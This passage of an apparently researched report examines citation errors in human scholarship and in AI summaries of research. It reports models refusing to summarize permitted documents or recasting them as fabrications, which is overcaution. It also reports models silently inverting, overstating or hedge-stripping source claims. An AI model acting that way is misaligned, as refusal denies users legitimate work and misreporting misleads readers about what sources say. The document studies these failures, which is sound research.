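For general science journals, *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals* reports an error rate of 25 percent in 250 random citations.

There is much less research on citation errors in the humanities. Cumberledge, Smith and Riley (2021) checked selected citations from *American Historical Review*, *Economic History Review*, *Isis* and two other history journals, recording whether each source fully, partially or not at all substantiated the claim. About 24 percent of the citations had an error. The true rate is probably higher, because historians' citation conventions make some references hard to check. The researchers could include a book only if the citation narrowed it to fewer than 100 pages.

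The American Psychological Association submits briefs to courts to explain what research shows. More than 25 percent of the citations in these briefs misrepresented the research, according to a machine-generated summary of *Why citation accuracy matters in psychological science*.

Comparable audits of philosophy journals are hard to find. Misattribution is probably a bigger risk there than in medical journals, because philosophers often set out views they are about to reject.

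### Citing at second hand

Some authors openly cite a review instead of the original study, which auditors record as a secondary quotation. Many auditors count this as an error even when the claim is right. Readers who follow the reference don't find the original evidence, the review's author gets credit for other people's data, and secondary quotations are often wrong.

Some authors cite a paper without opening it, and misprints in their references can reveal this. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury examined about 4,300 citations of a physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless and found 196 misprints in the volume number, page number or year. Only 45 were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two people are unlikely to make the same slip independently, so most of the repeats must come from authors copying each other's reference lists.

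Their simplest estimate gives the benefit of the doubt to whoever made each distinct misprint first and treats everyone who repeated it as a copier. If R is the share of citing authors who took the reference from the original, D the number of distinct misprints and T the total, then

R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

The people who made the original misprints may have been copying too, so Simkin and Roychowdhury also built a model. Each new citing author finds the paper through someone else's reference list. With probability R the author takes the details from the original, and otherwise copies them from the list. Either way, the author makes a fresh misprint with probability M. After N citations there are about N × M distinct misprints. The total grows faster:

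dT/dN = M + (1 − R)(1 − M) × T/N

The first term is the chance of a new misprint. The second is the chance that the author copies, makes no new slip, and happens to copy from a list that already has a misprint, which is true of a share T/N of them. If that share has settled down to a constant, T equals N × M / (R + M − RM). Combining this with D = N × M removes M:

R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D)

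For the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper, this gives 0.22, nearly the same as the simple estimate. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury extended the analysis to twelve famous papers and concluded that authors copy 70 to 90 percent of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

An author who copies a reference from a colleague's bibliography may still have read the paper earlier. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that before the internet, copying a reference from a list took about as much work as copying it from the paper itself, so someone with the paper at hand had little reason to use the list. They also appeal to Occam's razor, but concede that nobody can rigorously prove that copiers don't read. On the other hand, they count as a "reader" anyone who took the reference from a reliable database, even without opening the paper.

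The data are also noisy. Of 88 misprints that the researchers checked against the citing articles, 16 were errors in the citation database, and the authors had cited correctly. Some authors also repeated their own misprints from paper to paper, and allowing for that raises the simple estimate from 23 to 29 percent. Even with these corrections, the data don't support the idea that most people take references from the original. But the misprints are evidence of how authors obtain a reference, and we can learn little from them about whether authors then describe the paper correctly.

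A smaller study by Hoerman and Nowicke, which Simkin and Roychowdhury describe, addresses that question more directly. The sociologists Cole and Cole had quoted a passage by the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset with three distortions. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the same passage, and six of them contained all three distortions. They report that the passage's meaning had changed. The sample is tiny, but here the authors copied the quotation along with the reference.

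*Telephone Games* traces a longer chain of citations for the "inverse efficiency score," which psychologists use to combine speed and accuracy into one number. Most of them relied on what earlier users had written about the score, and several cited papers in its support that do not support it. The paper also retells Gould's story of the textbook myth that the early horse resembled a fox terrier. Gould traced the myth to a museum director's mistaken statement in 1904. The paper takes this story from a later source and marks it as secondhand.

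### The telephone effect

Cases like these could be exceptions, so Chen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in about 50,000 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair cite the same claim from the same original source, and they match on field and year of publication. Only one of them also cites an intermediary, a third paper that itself cites the original. If secondhand accounts distort claims, the paper that cites the intermediary should describe the original less faithfully.

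It does, but its average fidelity is only 0.06 lower on the 1-to-5 score of information change, or 1.5 percent of the scale. Chen and colleagues also found that when the intermediary describes the original poorly, the paper that cites both tends to do so too.

The true effect could well be larger than 0.06. Citing an intermediary doesn't prove that an author relied on it, or even read it. An author who knew the original only through a review but cited just the original would land in the comparison group and narrow the gap. The score also changes little when "probably" becomes "certainly". But the true effect could also be smaller, because papers matched on field and year still differ in many other ways. For instance, authors who cite both papers may be writing broad surveys that describe every finding more loosely. The direction of the result supports secondhand citing as a cause of error,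 but the size of the effect doesn't show that it is a major cause.

### Reading only the abstract

Baethge and Jergas advise authors not to quote from the abstracts of original articles. An abstract has room for the main result but often not for its limits, and authors also use it to persuade readers who may stop after 200 words. *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique* calls inaccuracy that favors a particular perspective "spin". Its discussion of citation and interpretation notes that the word suggests a conscious or unconscious wish to show results in the best light.

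Two of the studies above show how an accurate abstract can still mislead a reader. In their 2015 abstract, Jergas and Baethge give a "total quotation error" rate of 25.4 percent without mentioning that the main analysis mostly counts errors per reference. Someone who read only the abstract would probably conclude that a quarter of all quotations are wrong. Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that they "establish" the telephone effect, but they don't give its size. In the results section, they report the size as 0.06 and write that engagement with intermediaries "may contribute" to low fidelity, though they use "establish" again in the conclusion. An author who had read only the abstract could report the effect as large and proven without contradicting it.

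Two examples can't show how often abstracts claim more than their papers do. James and colleagues built an overstatement score, which is one way to find out.

It is even harder to establish how many scholars read only the abstract, because reading leaves no trace. The misprint studies don't help, because an author who found the abstract in a database and copied the reference correctly from there would count as having read the paper.

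Chen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that reading only the abstract leads to errors. Across their whole dataset, authors described open-access papers more faithfully than other papers, after adjusting for factors such as field, year and the number of authors. We would expect this if paywalls leave many authors with only the abstract. But those authors might instead have relied on someone else's summary, which would be secondhand citing. Open-access papers may also differ from the rest in ways that the adjustment misses. Abstract-only reading is a sensible explanation for some human errors, but the direct evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that authors copy references.

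### How a hypothesis became a fact

The third suspected cause is that claims get stronger as people retell them. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) traced one claim through the literature. Inclusion body myositis is a muscle disease, and many researchers believed that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibers and damages them. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language PubMed papers that addressed this belief, along with the 675 citations they used to discuss it.

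Ten of the papers contained the most relevant data. Four supported the belief, all from the same laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected fibers, and the other seven had five or fewer, in biopsies that typically contain thousands. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these data, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. The laboratory behind the supportive papers had also produced two of the critical ones, but it never again cited one of its own critical results.

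Greenberg also found papers that cited a source and changed its meaning. An early paper stated that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper that cites it states as fact that the deposits come before the other damage, though no new experiment had settled the question in between. Greenberg found 27 papers that presented this idea as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact. Of the 37 citations supporting it, nine led to papers that didn't address the order of events.

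Greenberg calls this change "citation transmutation". It counts as amplification in this report, though Greenberg uses that word for the spread of a belief through papers that contain no data on it.

Some citations nearly reverse what the source reported. One study found no β amyloid or its precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibers in the other two, yet three later papers cite it as confirming the claim. Another paper suggested that the deposits might be a side effect unrelated to the death of muscle fibers, but it was later cited as evidence that researchers widely accepted β amyloid's role in the disease.

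Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of citations linking one paper to the next. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95 percent of all the paths. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, but supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553, because each new citation can extend many existing chains. The three citations that turned the weak result into a confirmation led to 7,848 supportive paths within ten years.

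Research on surgery to remove colorectal cancer that has spread to the lungs shows a similar pattern. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports that the researchers who wrote 51 follow-up studies mostly cited others who shared their belief in the operation, and that a paper questioning its effectiveness received only two citations.

### The 1980 letter on opioids

The best-known example of a claim that was exaggerated as others repeated it comes from a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. They reported on the files of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among the patients given narcotics who had no history of addiction, they found only four reasonably well-documented cases of it. They concluded that addiction is rare in medical patients with no such history,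 but they gave no evidence about people who take opioids at home for months.

Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 citations of the letter. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing article had presented the letter's conclusions. They found that 72.2 percent of the articles cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 80.8 percent didn't mention that the letter's patients had been in the hospital. Eleven other letters that the same journal printed at about the same time had a median of 11 citations.

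These two percentages measure different things. Porter and Jick did find that addiction was rare, so citing them for this is faithful if the claim is limited to hospital patients with no history of addiction. Omitting the hospital setting is a better sign of amplification, though an author who cited the letter only to criticize it might have had no need to mention the setting. Some citing authors went much further. CBS News quoted one who had written that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

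The letter's title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", may have caused some of the misreporting. It doesn't mention that the patients were in hospital and had no history of addiction, so an author who read only the title would have written the kind of sentence that Leung and colleagues kept finding. Citing the letter secondhand could have led to the same error. A case like this doesn't show which cause was responsible, and the causes may well work together.

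Commercial interest also played a part. Citations rose sharply after OxyContin, a long-acting opioid, came on the market in the mid-1990s. Leung and colleagues believe the pattern of citation contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears of addiction.

Greenberg's network, the opioid letter and Stang's critique of the Newcastle-Ottawa scale all drew attention because something had gone badly wrong. Baethge and Jergas excluded audits of single papers from their average for this reason. The cases show that retelling can make claims stronger and turn criticism into support, but they can't establish that it usually does, because most auditors never recorded the direction of the errors. Baethge and Jergas also mention time pressure, misreading, and references that authors forget to update when they revise a manuscript, none of which obviously favors stronger claims.

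### What each cause predicts for an AI system

If secondhand accounts cause errors, an AI system should misreport an author more often when it works from other people's accounts of a paper than when it works from the paper itself. A fair test would use the same system, the same questions and texts of similar length, since shortening a text also loses information. Equal error rates would count against the prediction. The Ortega passage suggests a stricter prediction, that if the account contains a mistake, the system's report should tend to contain the same mistake. A system that reliably detected such mistakes would behave differently from the human authors in that example.

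If reading only the abstract causes overstatement, a system given just the abstract should state findings with more certainty than the body of the paper supports, and should do so more often than when it has the full text. Its reports have to be checked against the body, because a check against an overstated abstract would find nothing wrong. The gap should be widest for papers whose abstracts go furthest beyond their evidence. If reports based on the full text overstate findings just as often, lack of access to the full text is not the cause.

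Amplification predicts that a system should strengthen claims more often than it weakens them, and should turn criticism into agreement more often than the reverse.

Raw counts of errors can make a system seem to favor one side when it doesn't. Suppose it summarizes 900 authors who support a claim and 100 who reject it, and reverses the positions of 2 percent of each group. It misreports 18 supporters as critics and only 2 critics as supporters, so it seems to lean strongly toward criticism, although its error rate is the same for both groups. If the group sizes were swapped, it would seem to lean toward agreement. A test for such a lean should therefore compare the share of critics reversed with the share of supporters reversed, and the share of cautious claims strengthened with the share of firm claims weakened.

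There is good reason to think this prediction could fail. Greenberg explains the human pattern partly by incentives, since researchers who repeat an accepted claim may find it easier to publish and win grants. A language model doesn't have these incentives, although it learned to write from the work of people who did. If human errors lean toward stronger claims mainly because of such incentives, AI errors might overstate and understate claims equally often, or understate them more often.

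## Experiments on summaries of research findings

The simplest way to test whether a model tends to strengthen claims is to give it one scientific text and compare its summary with the original. The model doesn't search for or choose between sources, so any change in a claim was introduced when the model summarized the text.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models dating from 2023 to early 2025, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Of the 4,900 summaries they collected, 4,300 were of abstracts from 200 papers in eight leading journals, half of them medical. The other 600 were of 100 full-length medical articles.

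Two coders marked whether the results in each text included a broad claim. A third, who didn't know where the texts came from, repeated the work on 100 of them. Kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, far above the 0.31 that Sarol's students reached on their error labels. The coders probably agreed more because they were looking for grammatical features, which are easier to agree on than whether a citation is fair.

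### Three ways to broaden a finding

When a summary omits a claim's quantities, the claim becomes what Peters and Chin-Yee call a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such youths.

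In one example of the move to the present tense, a trial found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned one paper's description of its results into a recommendation. The paper described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for preventing further heart trouble. In its summary, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for heart patients.

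Recommendations contribute little to the totals. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results for the four older models, which wrote 800 summaries in response to a plain request. A new generic appeared in 148 summaries and a new present-tense claim in 117, while 62 and 47, respectively, changed in the opposite direction. Only 19 summaries gained a recommendation, while 30 lost one.

### Results by model

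The percentages that Peters and Chin-Yee report for each model are net differences from the original texts. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries, a net difference of 45 percentage points. ChatGPT-4o had broadened the claims in 48 abstracts and narrowed them in 3.

The table covers the six newer models on those 100 abstracts. The first three columns of numbers show results for a plain request, and the last shows results for a prompt with an instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

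| Model | Narrow abstracts broadened (of 80) | Broad abstracts narrowed (of 20) | Net difference | Net difference, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 | 26 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 | 21 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 | 20 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 11 | 4 |

Across all prompts, the Claude models ranged from −1 to 20 points, ChatGPT-4o from 45 to 60 and DeepSeek from 26 to 67. Peters and Chin-Yee report a range of 69 to 73 for LLaMA 3.3, but their table lists 56 for one prompt.

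The net difference between broadened and narrowed summaries can hide how often a model broadens a narrow claim. ChatGPT-4o broadened 60 percent of the narrow abstracts and narrowed 15 percent of the broad ones, while LLaMA 3.3 broadened 89 percent and narrowed 10 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 17.5 percent and narrowed 15 percent, a difference too small to be meaningful with only 20 broad abstracts. The older Claude 2, tested on all 200 abstracts, broadened 11 percent of the narrow ones and narrowed 12 percent of the broad ones. ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 therefore tended clearly toward broader claims, but a model can summarize research without doing so.

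Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models tended to do worse. On the medical abstracts, LLaMA's net difference rose from 31 points to 69 between versions, and Claude's rose from −1 to 11 and then 20. OpenAI's models went from 14 (GPT-3.5) to 30 (GPT-4 Turbo) to 45 (ChatGPT-4o), then fell to 21 with ChatGPT-4.5. One explanation they offer, but didn't test, is that developers train models on human ratings, and raters may prefer answers that sound confident and widely applicable.

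### The comparison with expert digests

Each of the 100 full-length articles also had a short digest in *NEJM Journal Watch*, written by medical experts for clinicians. The models' summaries were significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad claim, but the digests were not. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the digests (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

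That doesn't mean the models made broad claims 4.85 times as often. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

Broad claims appear in 20 percent of the original medical abstracts, so the odds are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. They appear in 65 percent of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, so the odds are 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.86. The odds ratio is 1.86 / 0.25, or about 7.4, but broad claims are only 3.25 times as common in the summaries.

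The gap between an odds ratio and a ratio of percentages widens as events become more common. Peters and Chin-Yee's statistical model gives LLaMA 3.3 an odds ratio of 39 on abstracts, but the share of its summaries with a broad claim, 89 percent, is about four and a half times the originals' 20 percent. If 20 percent of the digests contained a broad claim, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55 percent of the models' summaries did, or 2.7 times the digests' share.

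The abstract of the paper nevertheless says "nearly five times more likely", and the press repeated it. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* says models are "five times more likely" than experts to oversimplify. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* goes further, saying models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 percent of cases, though the coders never judged accuracy.

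The comparison has two other limits. It included GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek but no Claude model, so it did not compare the experts with the model family that stayed closest to the abstracts. The experts also write careful digests for doctors, which makes them a demanding standard, and university press officers would probably have been a lower one.

### Asking for accuracy, and lowering the temperature

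Peters and Chin-Yee tried two prompts besides the plain request. In one, they told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, which made no significant difference. The other, which included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies", nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim (odds ratio 1.90, 95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Of the six models that received it, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than with the plain request, while the other five did worse, DeepSeek by 41 points.

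Nobody knows why this happens. Peters and Chin-Yee mention that people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, and tentatively suggest that something similar may happen in a model. Alternatively, the prompt may have led to longer summaries, which are more likely to include a broad claim.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At 0, the model nearly always chooses the most likely word. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 400 summaries at 0, and the odds of a broad claim were 76 percent lower than at 0.7. (They write "76% less likely", but this too is a change in odds.) They recommend a temperature of 0 when the stakes are high, although many chat interfaces don't let users change it.

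### Does a change of tense misstate the author?

Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the experiment measures changes in wording, so its numbers could be accurate even if the models misstated nothing. Abstracts are the most restrained part of a paper, discussion sections routinely go further, and people expect a summary to do some interpreting. A summary can therefore count as an overgeneralization even if most readers would reasonably have inferred the same thing.

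The point about abstracts is weaker because the models' summaries of full-length articles, including their discussion sections, were still far more likely than the articles to contain a broad claim (odds ratio 6.72). A model given only the abstract also can't determine whether the authors make broader claims elsewhere.

The point about wording is stronger, because in Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown for the older models, the number of newly broadened summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense with every prompt. A generic is in the present tense by definition, so the overall measure comes close to counting tense changes. Some of these changes are harmless. For example, one abstract said that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote "The study concluded that bariatric surgery is associated with" fewer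 such cancers, and still specified adults with obesity.

Other examples under the same heading are much worse. Among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The coders recorded a change of tense, but the summary also turned a correlation into a cause, which none of the three shifts covers. The count therefore misses some important changes, such as this one, while including others that hardly matter. Authors also present correlations as causes. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) found a causal claim in 31.0 percent of 81,132 conclusions.

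Some readers take a finding stated in the present tense to apply more widely than the same finding in the past tense, and others don't. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees. They also ran 50 trials each with ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each finding had three versions: a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), one in the past tense, and one with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely the finding applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to everyone.

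Overall, the past tense lowered the rating by 0.36 points and a hedge lowered it by 0.30. So readers take a generic statement as the broader claim, but the difference is modest and varies a lot between groups. Peters and colleagues' coefficients imply that the past tense lowered ratings by roughly a quarter of a point among laypeople, nearly three quarters of a point among psychologists, and hardly at all for the two language models.

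The objection is partly right for lay readers. Changing "was" to "is" does little to the message, and keeping "was" would not stop them from generalizing too far. But an author's position is what the author meant, and authors in these fields are specialists. If psychologists read "was" as a clearly narrower claim than "is", those who write "was" probably mean the narrower claim. In that case, changing "was" to "is" overstates their position, though usually mildly, and a model that treats the two forms as nearly equivalent may not preserve the difference.

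The participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant result of medium size. Of those who made a choice, 64 percent picked "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6 percent picked the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 picked the bare version in 52 percent of its trials, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 4 percent. In one answer, ChatGPT-5 explained that hedging "can dilute the message". One participant criticized the past tense because they thought "was effective" might suggest that a treatment "used to be effective but now it is not".

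Participants rated isolated sentences, so the ratings can't establish how readers would interpret the same sentences in a full summary. Nobody measured what the participants already believed about statins or gossip.

### Lost hedges

A model can also make a claim more certain without making it broader. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested models from several developers for this. In one example, a radiology report gives a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. The model Qwen3, paraphrasing the report, stated that the disease was the explanation.

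The experiments used 397 single-sentence findings from the Wright dataset and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Models paraphrased each sentence or rewrote it, either as science news or in simple language for a patient. GPT-5.4-mini then judged which of the two versions expressed more certainty, without being told which was the original.

Between 37.5 and 64 percent of the paraphrased findings changed in certainty, as did up to 75 percent of those rewritten as news. These rates include slight changes that people often disagree about. When 129 annotators judged a sample of the pairs of original and rewritten findings, their agreement was only about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha. GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human judgment better than a typical annotator did, so it is a reasonable tool for assessing these changes despite the disagreement.

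On the scientific findings, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4-nano and LLaMA 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often.

LLaMA 3.3 broadened claims the most in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, so a model can frequently broaden claims without frequently making single sentences more certain. They noticed that broadened claims often kept words like "suggests" and "may". "The drug may help children" is hedged as much as "The drug may have helped these 40 children", but it is a much broader claim.

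Belem and colleagues then tested whole documents, including a summarization task meant to resemble a literature review. Across 500 academic abstracts, 15 to 25 percent of the claims that could be matched with the original changed in certainty. This time, all five models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, by a factor of 3 to 11. This task is the closest to what a research assistant does, but its results are the least reliable because nobody has checked the matching and scoring of whole documents against human judgments.

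Repeated rewriting made some errors more common. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20 percent of the radiology sentences on the first paraphrase and 40 percent by the fifth. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first paraphrase. A deep research system that passes notes through several agents could lose a hedge at any handover, but these results suggest that hedges on research findings are most likely to be lost in the first summary.

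Belem and colleagues found the opposite of what Peters and Chin-Yee found about prompts and temperature. Setting the temperature to 0 raised the rate of changed certainty by 9 to 20 percent, mostly by making claims more certain. An instruction not to hallucinate lowered the rate when added to one about preserving meaning. The two experiments used different models and texts and measured different outcomes, so both could be right. But neither setting the temperature to 0 nor avoiding accuracy prompts is safe general advice.

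An instruction to preserve certainty made rewrites about as likely to raise certainty as to lower it, but about 40 percent still changed it.

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos tended to lose conversational hedges, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. A summary may therefore make a scientist who says "I guess" in an interview sound surer than one who writes "may" in a paper.

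A user's prompt can also encourage a model to drop qualifiers. The standard prompt in *A systematic evaluation and benchmarking of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* (2026) includes instructions to preserve nuance but avoid "unnecessary qualifiers", leaving the model to decide which are unnecessary. The stricter prompt in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) includes an instruction to keep "may be associated with" and not replace it with "causes".

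### Newer models

Newer models do better on some measures, but none of the evidence shows that they have stopped overstating sources. No one seems to have published a full repeat of Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment on 2026 models. Grawitch tried their three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not reliably produce the broad claims. Grawitch notes that this was an informal test on a single article.

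Belem and colleagues' comparison of smaller and larger models offers better evidence. In the news task, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 74.8 percent of findings, compared with 55.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus still made more findings more certain (31.7 percent) than less certain (24.0 percent). GPT-5.4 changed slightly more findings than the smallest model in its family (46.1 against 44.3 percent), but it made only 15.1 percent more certain, so it weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them. Gemini improved only slightly. Weakening "shows" to "suggests" also misreports the source, but it doesn't fit the human pattern of strengthening claims when retelling them.

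In the most recent test, *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable, whether anyone had already studied a research question. The 40 questions came from newly accepted papers, so the right answer was no. The systems often cited an earlier paper as answering the question fully or in all but one key part. Of 43 such claims, 34 overstated how much the cited paper covered, since it differed from the question in several key parts. When the systems checked the same papers one by one, they rejected 31 of the 34 claims.

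The problem persisted when Zyskind gave all six systems the same papers, so differences in which papers they found don't explain it. When asked for a yes or no, the systems judged 92 percent of the questions to be unstudied, but they said so plainly in only 52 percent of their ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgments and their answers.

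Unlike summaries of one abstract, these answers draw on several papers at once. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) scored reports that also draw on several papers. The share of conclusions that were noticeably stronger than the cited evidence ranged from about a quarter for GPT-5.6 systems to around nine in ten for Gemini Deep Research. But Zyskind's paper checks suggest that today's best models can usually tell what a study covers when that is the only question. They lose part of that information when they write the answer.

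## Experiments on summaries of contested claims and arguments

The texts in those experiments mostly reported findings that don't conflict with what a model learned in training. But an assistant also has to summarize authors who are wrong or who argue for something controversial. In those cases, the model's training can make the summary differ from what the author wrote.

Zahraei and colleagues measured this with FAITHCONFLICT, a dataset of 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair are identical except for their central claims, which conflict. Language models generally accept one claim and reject the other. Each document is about 264 words long and presents its claim as the confirmed conclusion of a large study by several institutions.

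Of the pairs, 386 are about safety-related subjects (health, scientific misinformation and prejudice), such as whether Covid vaccines permanently alter human DNA. Another 248 are about factual or mathematical questions, such as whether the Sun orbits the Earth. The remaining 306 are about contested questions in politics, morality, history and science.

### One pair and eight possible summaries

In one pair, the first document says infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden infant death, which is standard medical advice. The second says they should sleep on their stomachs "for the deepest and safest sleep". The table gives an invented summary of the second document for each of the eight behaviors that Zahraei and colleagues distinguish.

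| Behavior | Summary of the stomach-sleeping document | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | "A large study confirmed that infants sleep deepest and most safely on their stomachs." | Yes |
| Transparent disclaimer | The same sentence, then "[Note: this contradicts medical advice.]" | Yes |
| Hedging | "A study claims that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs." | No |
| Editorial labeling | "A study falsely concluded that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs." | No |
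| Appended correction | "A study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. However, they should sleep on their backs." | No |
| Interpretive reframing | "This appears to be a fictional study of infant sleep." | No |
| Refusal | "I can't summarize this document." | No |
| Silent inversion | "A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their backs." | No |

The main measure, FaithGap, compares how often a model is faithful to the two kinds of document:

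FaithGap = share of agreeable documents reported faithfully − share of disagreeable documents reported faithfully

Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized 99.0 percent of the agreeable documents faithfully and 66.7 percent of the disagreeable ones, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. A model that was simply bad at summarizing would fail about equally often on both kinds and have a gap near zero.

Zahraei and colleagues asked 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models, some from different stages of the same model's training) for one-sentence summaries. An LLM judge labeled the behaviors. In a sample of 100 summaries, the majority of five human annotators always agreed with the judge on whether the summary was faithful.

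### Silent inversion and refusal

All 22 checkpoints had a gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 points. In each of the five open model families, the larger finished model had a wider gap than the smaller one. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger than any model in those families, had a gap of 15.8 points, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu-3 had one of 23.2.

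The gap also doesn't show what went wrong. The last two columns of this table cover only the disagreeable documents on safety-related subjects.

| Model | Gap, all subjects | Faithful | Silently inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 7.2 | 87.3% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 26.1 | 55.7% | 27.5% |
| Tulu-3 70B, before preference training | 4.2 | 90.9% | 6.2% |
| Tulu-3 70B, after preference training | 31.2 | 36.3% | 46.9% |
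| GPT-4o | 20.5 | 60.4% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3 | 42.0% | 1.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, but it almost never inverted a safety-related claim. Its main failure was refusal, at 46.6 percent. A refusal is unhelpful, but the user knows there is no summary. Someone who reads one of Tulu-3's inversions learns the opposite of what the document states and has no reason to suspect it.

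The 46.9 percent figure depends heavily on the setup. The models had also received the instruction "You are a helpful assistant". Without it, the same Tulu-3 checkpoint inverted 27.2 percent of these documents, and another 17.4 percent of its summaries contained a visible label such as "falsely".

### How training widens the gap

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it in further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example pairs a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

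The gap grew most during DPO. It rose from 4.2 to 31.2 points for Tulu-3 70B and from 5.0 to 11.3 points for OLMo-3 7B. A final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers changed the gap only slightly. DPO also made Tulu-3's failures harder to notice. On safety-related subjects, silent inversion rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent, while hedging rose only from 2.3 to 4.9 percent.

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that in the preference data, a faithful summary of a harmful claim counts as the worse answer. If so, removing the safety examples from training should shrink the gap. They trained their own models both ways, and after DPO the gap on safety-related subjects was 40.4 points with the safety examples and 32.9 without them. They call safety training "a primary driver" of the problem, but more than four fifths of the gap remained without it. Models may also learn to correct falsehoods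 from examples unrelated to safety.

A second experiment gives better evidence that preferences matter. When Zahraei and colleagues reran DPO on pairs in which the faithful summary was the better answer, the overall gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7.

### Reasoning before answering

Zahraei and colleagues also told the models to think step by step about what the document claims before summarizing it. This widened the gap for 17 of the 22 checkpoints. For Llama-3.1 70B, it grew from 26.1 points to 40.7. The gap narrowed for four Tulu-3 checkpoints and stayed almost the same for Claude Sonnet.

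Claude Sonnet's rate of faithful reports fell from 66.7 to 10.3 percent for disagreeable documents and from 99.0 to 42.4 percent for agreeable ones, so the gap between the two stayed at about 32 percentage points. Its reasoning often included arguments that the document was misinformation, and it then described the document as a fabrication or a thought experiment instead of reporting the claim.

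### Political and moral claims

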